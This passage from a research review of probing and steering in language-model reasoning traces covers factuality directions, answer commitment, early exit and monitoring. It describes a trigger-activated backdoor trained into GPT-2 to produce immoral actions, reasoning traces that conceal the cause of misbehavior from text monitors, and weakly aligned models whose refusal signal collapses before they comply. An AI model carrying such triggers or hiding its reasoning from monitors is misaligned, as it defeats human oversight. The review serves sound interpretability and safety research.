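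From early in the trace, probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct. Their AUROC dipped slightly at first, then rose steadily to about 0.94 by the end. The pattern was nearly the same in traces with at most eight BACKs, so a few very long searches didn't cause it. But a high score near the end is partly expected, because by then the trace contains much of the arithmetic that determines the answer.

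Directions from probes and from average differences were most stable at attention heads, both between neighboring positions and across all positions. When measured across all positions, average-difference directions were the most stable of the three kinds in every part of the network. At the heads, the average-difference directions for reachability and for final-answer correctness had cosines of around 0.5 with each other, so the two properties seem to be related but distinct.

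The positions in the stability measure are kinds of token, such as the first number in an operation, the operator, the result, or BACK. A direction for results draws on results from all stages of the search. High stability therefore mostly means that correctness looks similar at results and at operators, and it doesn't establish that correctness looks similar at the first move and the twentieth.

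Steering with the stable directions did not help the model solve problems. Nwadike and colleagues steered at different tokens, heads and strengths, and compared each steered run with an unsteered run on the same problem. The table shows final-answer results for three of the attention-head conditions, each on 256 problems.

| Direction | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
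|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 5 | 4 |
| Direct optimization | 5 | 3 |
| Probe, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

Reversing the direction gave no consistent change, and heads chosen for their strong signal did no better than random ones. Steering before every move changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. The vectors did change the length of traces and how often the model backtracked.

Five problems improved and four got worse, a net gain of one problem with a standard error of about three. This rules out a large benefit but not a gain of two percentage points. The wider search is more convincing because no method helped consistently across 236 conditions and 68,096 paired comparisons, even though that was enough for some conditions to look good by luck. The comparison of steering strengths used only 16 validation problems per setting, so the chosen strengths may not have been the best.

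The failure of direct optimization is informative because that vector was not a by-product of classification. However, its training raised the probability of a correct expression after a trace the model had already written, whereas steering has to change the search itself. The model is also very small and learned to imitate one search procedure, so larger models might have a usable correctness direction that this one lacks. But Jia and Mu found a similar gap between reading and steering in Gemma-2-9B, so the gap isn't limited to toy models.

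### Factuality over a conversation

A direction can also keep separating two classes of statement while the classes swap sides. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, using Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions and paired each with both answers, one factual and one not. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the factual answers from the others, using the activation at the word "Yes" or "No".

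Lampinen and colleagues first tested a prompt that declared today opposite day and then gave two examples of inverted answers. By the end, non-factual answers scored higher than factual ones. The regression might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, rather than which was true. For their main experiments, they therefore included opposite-day prompts in the training data, so that the direction had to pick out factual answers whether or not the model was supposed to give them.

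They measured the separation with a margin. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, the margin is:

margin = sum over questions of [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)]

If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the non-factual one scores −1, that question contributes 3. If the scores later become −1 and 1.5, it contributes −2.5. The probe's constant cancels in the subtraction, as does any shift that affects both answers equally, so the margin depends only on how far apart the two scores are and which is higher.

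Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout both, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The same probe was therefore still right about sound in a vacuum but systematically wrong about chakras.

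Gemma's own answers changed as well. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8 percent without the conversation to 0 percent after it, and on the consciousness questions from 86.4 to 36.4 percent. On general science it fell only from 99 to 95 percent. The consciousness questions are less clear evidence because the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is debatable, but the chakra questions were chosen to be less ambiguous.

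The inversion may mean that the direction stopped representing factuality for those questions. It may also mean that the direction had all along represented something closer to what the current speaker treats as true. Lampinen and colleagues favor an explanation of the second kind, in which the activations follow the role the model is playing.

Several of their results fit this. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker. The margin moved part of the way back after a single exchange in which the model criticized its earlier claims about chakras. Science-fiction stories, which are openly fictional, changed the margin much less than the conversations did. A lie detector based on the direction would fail in the same way under either explanation, but under the second, the direction could still help predict what the model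 will assert.

Model size may matter too. The inversion was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the smallest model may simply be worse at using a long context.

The effect of steering could also reverse. This experiment used a different direction, fitted at the token just before the answer, which pushed Gemma toward "Yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made Gemma more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still pushed Gemma toward "Yes". A steering vector that works in one long context may therefore do the opposite in another. The experiment doesn't show that the factuality direction itself affects answers, because that direction came from a later token.

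This finding comes from conversations with a chat model, but part of it probably applies to reasoning traces. The replayed conversation gave similar results to one the researchers held with Gemma itself, so the inversion seems to depend on the text in the context, whether or not Gemma wrote it. A reasoning trace also builds up a long context, and it often contains an argument for one answer, then a rejection of that answer and an argument for another. If a factuality direction follows the answer the text currently supports, its score for an answer would rise and fall as that support changes.

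However, a trace usually marks its assumptions with phrases like "suppose the answer is B", so it might be more like the science-fiction stories, which had little effect. These experiments don't settle which comparison is better.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that such changes are normal. They report that as a text goes on, the statistics of activations shift and more dimensions are needed to describe its concepts. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into thousands of directions, assume that concepts are independent from one moment to the next, which doesn't fit these findings.

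### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some experimental models replace the written trace with a series of vectors, each fed back into the network as the next input. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to do this on MoralChain, a set of 12,000 everyday moral dilemmas with both moral and immoral lines of reasoning.

Ramjee also trained the model to respond to two special tokens. An arming token was paired with immoral reasoning but a moral action. A release token had no effect alone, but the two together led to an immoral action in 87.6 percent of test cases. With either token alone, the model chose the moral action more than 91 percent of the time, so an armed model acts almost normally until the release token appears.

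Ramjee fitted a separate linear probe at each of the six vectors to distinguish cases with both tokens from cases with only the release token. Ramjee then tested whether the probes could distinguish cases with only the arming token from cases with neither. The outputs are nearly the same in these two test groups, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the action. Each count below is out of 1,000.

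| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed cases flagged | 887 | 839 | 774 | 702 | 631 | 563 |
| Unarmed cases flagged | 94 | 92 | 91 | 90 | 86 | 83 |
| AUROC, new pair | 0.951 | 0.922 | 0.874 | 0.803 | 0.724 | 0.651 |
| AUROC, training pair | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.978 | 0.962 | 0.943 |

The probes missed more and more armed cases, while false alarms hardly changed. The size of the decline in accuracy is uncertain because accuracy at the sixth position is 74.0 percent when calculated from the counts, but 58.3 percent in another table in the paper.

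Each position had its own probe, so the weaker transfer from one pair of conditions to the other doesn't show that a probe fitted early fails late. At the first position, activations in armed cases were more similar to those in cases with both tokens (cosine 0.9987) than to those in cases with neither (0.9952). By the sixth, they were less similar to those in cases with both (0.9948) than to those in cases with neither (0.9991). Ramjee's explanation is that the model first plans the immoral action and then suppresses it.

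A simpler possible explanation is that the probe only picked up leftover traces of the arming token, which appears in just one condition of each pair. Such a probe would also transfer well at first and worse further from the prompt. In either case, averaging over all six positions diluted the signal, lowering the AUROC on the new pair from 0.951 for the first position alone to 0.761.

### Evidence from longer traces

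Even in short written solutions, activations move to a different region at each step. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, had three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solve mathematics problems in numbered steps. Linear classifiers could identify the step number from the activation just before each step, with accuracy above 0.99 for the first step at every layer. In the instruction-tuned version's last layer, the average cosine between the first two of these activations was about 0.28, compared with 0.81 for the last two. Shifts like these can change the offset a probe needs even if its direction still works.

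A probe can still work after a large shift, though. When Sun and colleagues removed the formatting instructions, the new activations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the old ones, but the old step classifiers still reached accuracies of 0.83 to 0.93 at their best layers.

They also predicted whether the final answer would be correct. Features from the first steps gave an average AUROC of 0.63, and features from the last steps gave 0.83. The classifiers were trained separately, so the increase shows that correctness becomes easier to read, but not whether it stays along the same direction. The solutions typically had about five steps, so they were much shorter than most reasoning traces.

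In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a refusal probe on the final tokens of 256 examples, then applied this fixed direction to every token of reasoning models' traces, from the prompt to the end of the reasoning. On harmful requests, the refusal score rose and stayed high for most of the trace. In models with weak safety training, it then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, where a fixed template closes the reasoning, while well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

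Yin and colleagues conclude that the weaker models intend to refuse until something suppresses the intention. They have good evidence that the end of the trace matters. They disabled about 3 percent of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the refusal score there, and the success rate of harmful requests fell below 10 percent.

The high scores earlier in the trace are harder to interpret. The refusal examples came from harmful requests and the others from ordinary chats, so the probe may partly detect a harmful topic, which is present throughout the trace whether or not the model refuses. If so, the drop would mark the point where the score begins to reflect the decision. Testing this would require harmful requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, with labels for the middle of the trace.

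Fixed directions can also give sensible readings far from where they were fitted. *From Stories to Features* (2026) applied a set of concept vectors to Qwen3-8B's traces on 198 science questions and 500 mathematics problems, dividing each trace into 50 equal parts. Two measures of uncertainty started at about the same level in correct and incorrect traces. They then stayed lower in correct traces and fell sharply near the end, while in incorrect traces they remained high. A real measure of uncertainty should behave this way, but so might a measure of difficulty or hesitant wording.

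Dividing traces into equal parts creates a problem of its own. The point 90 percent of the way through is token 900 in one trace and token 9,000 in another, and the longer trace probably belongs to a harder problem. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, show how misleading length can be. They measured how directly activations travel through a trace:

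directness = distance from first to last activation / total length of the path

Length alone makes a path less direct. If each step went in a random direction, directness would be about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. Harder problems had less direct paths in the raw data, but after Gjølbye and colleagues corrected for length, they had more direct paths in programming, mathematics and logic. In programming, the median corrected correlation between difficulty and directness was +0.41 for reasoning models and −0.04 for comparable models without reasoning training.

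None of these studies trains a probe on the early part of traces thousands of tokens long and then tests it on the late part against fresh labels. The closest test went from late to early, and Kortukov and colleagues' probes, trained on final answers, did poorly on the early and middle parts of traces. Boppana and colleagues' single-token probes scored near chance, which they explain by noting that a model's leaning toward an answer changes at particular tokens, so an arbitrary token is unlikely to encode it. A direction could therefore keep its meaning and still give useless readings at most positions.

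Gjølbye and colleagues have published about 3 terabytes of traces and activations from reasoning models and their counterparts, indexed by problem, layer and token position. With this data, the missing test would take much less compute. The easiest property to start with would be whether the final answer is correct.

### A procedure for testing a direction

The following procedure keeps the different kinds of failure apart.

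1. **Label the property at each point without using the probe.** Resampling works for behavior that may come later, and an exact solver works for puzzles like ChainSearch.
2. **Fit early.** Train on one kind of token, such as sentence ends, from the first fifth of each trace. Then fix the weights, the constant and the threshold.
3. **Test late.** Apply the fixed probe to the same kind of token in the last fifth, on problems outside the training set. Compare traces of similar length, so that late tokens don't come mainly from hard problems.
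4. **Fit a second probe late.** Its score on new problems shows how readable the property still is at that point. The cosine between the two directions is also useful, but only next to the cosine between two directions fitted to separate halves of the early data, which shows how much they differ through sampling noise alone.
5. **Hold out topics.** Include questions about what the trace is discussing as well as unrelated ones, and score the held-out topics early and late. Otherwise a failure on a new topic could pass for a failure at a late position.
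6. **Check the sign as well as the accuracy.** An AUROC well below 0.5 means the direction still separates the cases but in reverse, which calls for a different response from an AUROC of 0.5.

The results can then be read together.

| Early probe on late tokens | Late probe on late tokens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High AUROC, threshold works | High AUROC | The direction still works |
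| High AUROC, threshold fails | High AUROC | The offset has shifted, so the threshold needs resetting |
| AUROC near 0.5 | High AUROC | The property is now readable along another direction |
| AUROC far below 0.5 | High AUROC | The direction has inverted |
| AUROC near 0.5 | AUROC near 0.5 | The property has faded or a linear probe can't read it there |

The sign needs checking separately for each topic. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.9 on eight topics and 0.1 on the two that the model argues about in its traces, the average is 0.74. The probe then looks mediocre, when it actually separates the classes well on all ten topics but with the sign reversed on two.

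## Finding when a model has settled on its answer

The final answer is a convenient property to track along a trace because the finished response supplies the label. Researchers want to know how early a model settles on its answer and whether the text shows it at that point. If a model settles in its first paragraph and then appears to weigh the options for forty more, the trace is misleading about when the model chose, and generating the extra paragraphs takes time and money.

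### Three readings of an unfinished trace

Boppana and colleagues cut traces at many points and compared three ways to predict the model's final answer from what came before each cut: an attention probe, forced answering (making the model pick an option at the cut) and a text monitor. The monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the trace so far and predicted which option the model would choose.

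The monitor's instructions were not to solve the question itself, to treat neutral discussion of an option as no evidence, and to reply "N/A" if the trace showed no leaning. Without these rules, a capable monitor could answer an easy question from its own knowledge and would usually match the model's choice, even if the trace contained nothing useful. A gap between the probe and the monitor therefore shows that the probe can predict the answer before the text indicates it, though a reader might still have guessed the answer from the question.

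Suppose the model eventually answers B. The three readings at one point in the trace might then combine as follows.

| Probe | Forced answer | Text monitor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | B | The text has kept up with the model |
| B | B | N/A | The answer is available inside the model, but the text doesn't indicate it yet |
| B | C | N/A | The model would say C now but is likely to change to B, or one reading is wrong |
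| Unsure | Unsure | N/A | The model hasn't settled, or the readings are too weak to tell |

The third row is possible because forced answering gives the model's current answer, while the probe predicts its eventual one. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) show in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that the two can differ. They took 90 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model held a correct answer, and inserted a sentence in which the model seemed to correct itself to a wrong one. An answer forced right after the insertion was correct in only 32.2 percent of cases. When the model kept reasoning instead, it finished with the correct answer in 93.6 percent of cases, nearly the same as without the insertion (94.4 percent).

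### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues applied the three readings to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern performative reasoning, meaning that the model is already confident in an answer but keeps writing what reads like deliberation without disclosing it.

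To measure the pattern, they divided traces into steps of 5 percent, fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, and compared the slopes:

gap = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

For example, suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.95 over a whole trace, and the monitor's from 0.15 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.80, so the gap is 0.65. If the probe's accuracy instead rises from 0.40 to 0.80 and the monitor's from 0.35 to 0.76, the slopes are 0.40 and 0.41, and the gap is 0.01.

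| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A gap near zero means that the text and the internal readings gain information at the same rate. Their accuracy can still differ, because a probe that was always 30 points more accurate than the monitor would also have a gap of zero. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and forced answering stayed somewhat more accurate than the monitor.

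Poor probe transfer, rather than an undecided model, could also explain some of R1's weaker early readings on the hard GPQA-Diamond questions, but it is unlikely to be the main explanation. The probes were trained only on MMLU, and R1's probe, averaged over all positions, was 88.0 percent accurate on MMLU and 67.8 percent accurate on GPQA-Diamond. However, forced answering uses no trained probe and gives almost the same gap for R1.

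Single-token linear probes averaged only 31.9 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent. The better attention probes for R1, which can also use the question's tokens, beat chance before the reasoning began.

Such a probe might only be detecting which option is correct, which on easy questions is nearly always the one the model chooses. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained a similar attention probe on Qwen3-8B's reasoning about MMLU questions and looked at 102 questions that the model got wrong. The probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct answer 11.5 percent of the time, so it was tracking the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

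Smaller models seem to settle later on the same questions. On MMLU, probe accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model starts near chance and climbs mainly in the second half of the trace, while R1's is high almost immediately. This fits the difficulty explanation, since a recall question is harder for a model that has stored fewer facts. However, the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models gave similar results to one another.

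Forced answering is also less reliable in the small models, because they would not end their reasoning so abruptly on their own. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, its accuracy fell in the second half of the trace, even though the models had more reasoning to draw on.

Han and colleagues did not find that the 7-billion-parameter model settled on its answer early. A quarter of the way through the model's reasoning, their probe was 29.4 percent accurate, compared with 26.7 percent for always guessing the most common letter. But the probe's input covered only the last 64 tokens, which usually didn't include the question.

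### Backtracking

R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had sudden realizations less often in traces where the probe was confident throughout. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step where one of these occurred, then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence started at 90 percent or more and never fell below that. These 215 of the 522 MMLU traces averaged 0.020 marked steps per step of reasoning, or one in 50, while the others averaged 0.045, or one in 22. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with 0.053 in the confident traces and 0.096 in the others. This suggests that the text after an early commitment isn't all for show, since words like "Wait" might otherwise appear equally often in both groups.

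Boppana and colleagues write in their abstract that such turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe, which overstates a difference of about a factor of two. Question difficulty could also explain the difference, because hard questions probably both lower the model's confidence and cause more backtracking.

A shift in the probe's output near each reconsideration in the text would be better evidence. Boppana and colleagues looked for changes of 20 percent in the probability of the leading answer, using windows of ten steps. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as elsewhere, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS showed a different pattern, and the results changed substantially with the window and the threshold. So a "Wait" makes it somewhat more likely that the model was uncertain at some point in the trace, but it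 doesn't reliably mark when its answer changed.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for a single sentence at which the answer becomes stable. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence p. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

rise at sentence i = p_i − p_(i−1)

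Suppose confidence is 0.10 with no reasoning and then 0.15, 0.12, 0.20, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.88 after the six sentences of a trace. Confidence rises most at sentence 4, by 0.65, so sentence 4 is the boundary. Scalena and colleagues also set a threshold halfway between the first and last values, here 0.49. If confidence is above the threshold, a forced answer counts as a final guess when it matches the answer from the full trace and as a mid-guess when it doesn't. Below the threshold, it counts as no guess.

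The rise was usually abrupt. In 3,119 mathematics traces from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of GPT-OSS, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depended heavily on the model. Google's Gemma 4 reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the tokens, depending on the benchmark, while gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43 to 68 percent. Many of these traces were short. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, gpt-oss-20b's traces averaged 306 tokens when they went straight to the final answer and 688 when they included a mid-guess.

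Scalena and colleagues then tested whether the text before the boundary matters more than the text after it. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition, they raised or lowered some of the numbers by 1 to 5. The model kept its original answer in 61 percent of runs when they changed 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95 percent when they changed the same share after it. With 50 percent changed, the figures were 27 and 72 percent.

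The two conditions differ in how much of the trace was kept, as well as in where the errors were. When the errors came before the boundary, Scalena and colleagues deleted the rest of the trace, so nothing later could correct them. When the errors came after it, they kept the whole trace, including the intact text that had been enough to produce the answer. A fairer test would damage the early numbers and let the model continue. The later text also has some effect, since damaging half its numbers changed 28 percent of the answers.

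Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to detect final guesses from activations. They trained the probes on MATH-500 and tested them on held-out MATH-500 problems and three other benchmarks. The table counts a signal as a detection if it comes at the boundary or within two sentences after it, and as early if it comes before.

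| Model | Detected, MATH-500 | Early, MATH-500 | Detected, other benchmarks | Early, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 6% | 69–97% | 3–20% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62% | 16% | 98–99% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 2% | 78–98% | 0–21% |

Oddly, the Gemma probe did worst on the benchmark it was trained for. An appendix lists 95 percent detection and 5 percent early signals for the best Gemma probe on MATH-500, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The labels come from forced answering, so the probes also learn that method's mistakes.

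A boundary from forced answering may come earlier than the point at which the outcome is nearly certain. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) estimated that point by sampling 16 continuations from each of nine cuts in a trace. For gpt-oss-20b, the median share of continuations that ended in the original answer didn't reach 90 percent until 80 percent of the way through the reasoning. That is later than any of Scalena and colleagues' averages for the model. But the tasks in *Many Solutions, One Answer* were different and had several valid solutions, so continuations could end in different correct answers.

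### Task difficulty or model family

The two main studies disagree about what determines how early a model settles. Boppana and colleagues emphasize task difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more. The studies analyzed different kinds of traces, which explains part of the disagreement. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. Boppana and colleagues kept such traces, which include their strongest examples of performative reasoning.

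If a model can immediately answer 80 of 100 questions on an easy benchmark and 20 of 100 on a hard one, averages over all the questions will differ greatly, because immediate answers dominate only the easy benchmark. Scalena and colleagues' filter leaves at most 20 questions from the easy benchmark and at most 80 from the hard one, all of which needed reasoning. This removes much of the difference in difficulty, so it is unsurprising that the model seems to matter more.

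Scalena and colleagues measured confidence from an answer's first token, so they also discarded traces in which a different answer began with the same token, as 420 and 49 might. This happened in 51 of Gemma 4's 90 AIME traces but only 3 of gpt-oss-20b's 367.

The boundary's position is a fraction of the trace's length, so it depends on how much a model writes after settling, whereas Boppana and colleagues' gap depends on when the text starts to indicate the answer. If two models settle after 200 tokens and one stops at 400 while the other keeps checking until 1,000, their boundaries are at 50 and 20 percent. Gemma 4's early boundary could therefore mean that it settles quickly, checks at length, or both.

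Boppana and colleagues' results show that the gap also depends on the model. On the same GPQA-Diamond questions, it was 0.227 for GPT-OSS and 0.012 for R1.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on seven benchmarks in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. At each step, they checked whether an internal signal for the correct answer was strong and whether the text had stated that answer. The two checks agreed on 61.9 percent of steps on average. Agreement varied more across benchmarks than across models, and a statistical test on the four main models found no significant difference between them.

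That test compares averages, which hide large differences on individual benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, agreement was about 90 percent for four models and between 13 and 25 percent for the other five. Neither difficulty nor model family explains the split, since the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 were in the high group and the 14-billion-parameter version in the low one. The split may come partly from how each model formats its answers.

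Difficulty and model both seem to matter, but we can't tell from these studies which matters more. A much better comparison would measure the gap and the boundary for the same models on the same questions, without the filter.

### Stopping early

A probe that detects when a model has settled on its answer can also save tokens, because the reasoning can be stopped at that point. Boppana and colleagues stopped each trace when the probe's confidence in one option passed a threshold, then used that option as the answer. The table shows their results for a threshold of 95 percent.

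| | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved on MMLU | 67.7% | 61.3% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, relative to full reasoning | 96.7% | 94.9% |
| Tokens saved on GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, relative to full reasoning | 100.8% | 98.2% |

The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80 percent on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond but doesn't state the thresholds used. In the main text, R1 saves 68 percent on MMLU at a 95 percent threshold and 50 percent on GPQA-Diamond at an 80 percent threshold, keeping 97 percent of its original accuracy on both. The 80 percent saving on MMLU presumably comes from a looser threshold, probably with a larger loss of accuracy.

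If early exit keeps 97 percent of the original accuracy, a model that got 90 of 100 questions right would get about 87 right. The apparent gain for R1 on GPQA-Diamond is probably noise, since it amounts to about one extra correct answer on a 157-question test set.

Scalena and colleagues report token savings of up to 55 percent in their abstract and up to 35 percent in their conclusion. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first sentence that the probe classified as a final guess saved 39 percent of tokens but kept only 89 percent of the original accuracy. Waiting for five such sentences in a row saved 26 percent of tokens and kept 98 percent of the accuracy. On logic puzzles, the same probe saved only 6 percent of tokens, and accuracy fell from 97 to 86 percent.

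Early exit might also improve accuracy if models often talked themselves out of correct answers. Zhou and colleagues express the expected gain as a difference between two probabilities:

gain from stopping now = P(current answer is correct) − P(final answer is correct)

A probe for final correctness estimates only the second term. Two traces can each have a 50 percent chance of ending correctly, even though the first trace's current answer has a 75 percent chance of being right and the second's has a 25 percent chance. Stopping now would raise the chance of a correct answer by 25 points for the first trace and lower it by 25 points for the second.

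To measure the gain from stopping early, Zhou and colleagues took 379 points where the 1.5-billion-parameter model held a correct answer and sampled four continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and all four continuations kept the answer at 348 of the 379 points. Even a rule that stopped every trace at its best point would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points with this model and 2.5 with the 7-billion-parameter version. None of the practical rules they tested raised accuracy while saving tokens. Early exit is therefore mainly useful for saving tokens, at least for these models on mathematics.

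### What early commitment shows

When a model settles on its answer early, much of the text that follows probably has little effect on that answer. Li and colleagues replaced the text of steps where the internal signal they measured had stopped changing, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Replacing neighboring or random steps lowered accuracy more.

But idle text isn't necessarily deceptive, and Boppana and colleagues write that they don't mean "performative" to imply deception. Reinforcement learning mostly rewards the final answer, so it does little to make a model stop writing as soon as it could answer. Their prompt also asked the models to analyze each question step by step, so a trace that goes through all four options after the answer is already predictable may be following that instruction.

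Text that changes nothing in most traces can still be useful. Most checks of correct answers find no mistake and leave the answer unchanged, but Zhou and colleagues' inserted errors show that further reasoning can correct a mistake when there is one. The commitment boundary tends to hide this benefit because Scalena and colleagues define a final guess by looking back from the end of the trace. If a late check overturns a confident answer, their definition makes that answer a mid-guess and puts the check in the useful part of the trace.

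Reasoning can also change a model's confidence without changing its choice. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's answer without reasoning matched its usual answer on 67 percent of questions. Reasoning mainly concentrated probability on the leading candidate, and that probability is part of the forecast.

It is harder to tell whether the model has adopted an answer that a probe can decode. Han and colleagues tested whether the probe instead picks up whatever option the model is about to mention. They gave Qwen3.5-4B synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers and had it write out its reasoning with its built-in thinking mode turned off. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6 percent of the time. A probe for the final answer, applied to the same activations, was right 22.1 percent of the time,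 compared with 18.6 percent for guessing.

This doesn't account for Boppana and colleagues' result. With Qwen3-8B on MMLU, Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern: the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option mentioned, and it could be decoded even before the model had named any option. The model, task, type of probe and positions all differed between the two experiments, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. Researchers who decode answers just before the model names an option should therefore also test a probe for the next option mentioned.

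A probe that predicts the model's final answer may not have detected a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Boppana and colleagues have good evidence that their probes predict the model's choice, and some evidence of uniformity because the probes transfer from MMLU to GPQA-Diamond. They didn't test whether the probe readings for related questions are logically consistent, or whether the model uses the decoded information when it reasons normally.

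Forced answering is only partial evidence that a model was already using the answer in its reasoning. It shows that the model can produce the answer when prompted, but the prompt itself may trigger the computation. For example, a model that can name the capital of France after one sentence of reasoning may not have relied on that answer while writing the sentence.

Researchers can also read information from a model's activations without being able to use it to control the output. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes that recovered the carried digits in addition problems from the activations of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Dalton then replaced activations with ones from problems that had the opposite carry. In 64 test pairs, the main version of this swap never produced the answer that the changed carry implied. The model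 might not use the decoded carry, or it might store the carry in more places than the swap reached. There is some evidence of control over final answers, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports can be decoded before any reasoning and changed by steering along the probe's direction.

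## Testing probes on misbehavior that the written reasoning conceals

A probe that predicts a multiple-choice answer a few paragraphs early has limited value for safety, because the answer soon appears in the text anyway. Probes would be much more useful if they could catch misbehavior whose cause the text never mentions. Several studies report that they can, but some compare the probe with a weak text monitor, and others test it on traces that may not conceal anything.

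### What a fair comparison needs

The test should include traces that leave out the cause of the misbehavior and score them separately. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 traces and admits it in 90 of them. A text monitor catches 88 of the 90 and none of the other 10, while a probe catches 80 of the 90 and 5 of the 10. The text monitor catches more overall, 88 against 85, but only the probe catches any of the concealed cases. Flagging a trace whenever either monitor does would catch at least 93 of the 100.

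*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents misleading traces on ordinary prompts, with no planted hints or edited text, but describes them as rare. Researchers therefore usually plant a hint, so they know the possible cause, but the situation is artificial.

It is better to identify concealed cases by running the model with and without a hint to see whether the hint changes the answer, then checking separately whether the trace mentions the hint. Collecting the cases that a text monitor missed is easier, but that monitor then scores zero by construction, and a better reader might have caught some of them. *Towards Agentic Failure Analysis* measures the hint's effect and its mention separately, as susceptibility and acknowledgment. Acknowledgment only requires a reference to the hint, so a trace can meet it without stating that the hint decided the answer.

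We also have to test both monitors on the same traces and at the same false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless traces a monitor flags. If a probe catches 60 percent of bad traces while flagging 20 percent of harmless ones, and a text monitor catches 40 percent while flagging 2 percent, we can't tell which is better. The text monitor might catch more than 60 percent if its threshold were set so that it also flagged 20 percent of harmless traces.

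The text monitor should be a strong model that sees the prompt, the trace, and ideally some labeled examples. A probe usually learns from hundreds or thousands of labeled traces, so it may beat a monitor given only a short instruction because of that training rather than because it reads activations.

A word-frequency classifier helps separate these explanations. The usual version counts the words in each trace, gives more weight to words that appear in few traces (TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression to the results, using the same labels as the probe. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe may only be detecting vocabulary. If the probe does better, it could still be detecting meaning in the text that a careful reader would notice.

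Finally, the test needs scenarios unlike the training data. Otherwise any of these methods could succeed by learning the quirks of one dataset.

### Predicting whether a response will be harmful

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tried to predict from a model's trace whether the model would comply with a harmful request. This can be hard to tell from the text, because the model may call the request illegal and also plan how to fulfill it. In one of their examples, the model reasons that it should not answer but then gives the requested instructions.

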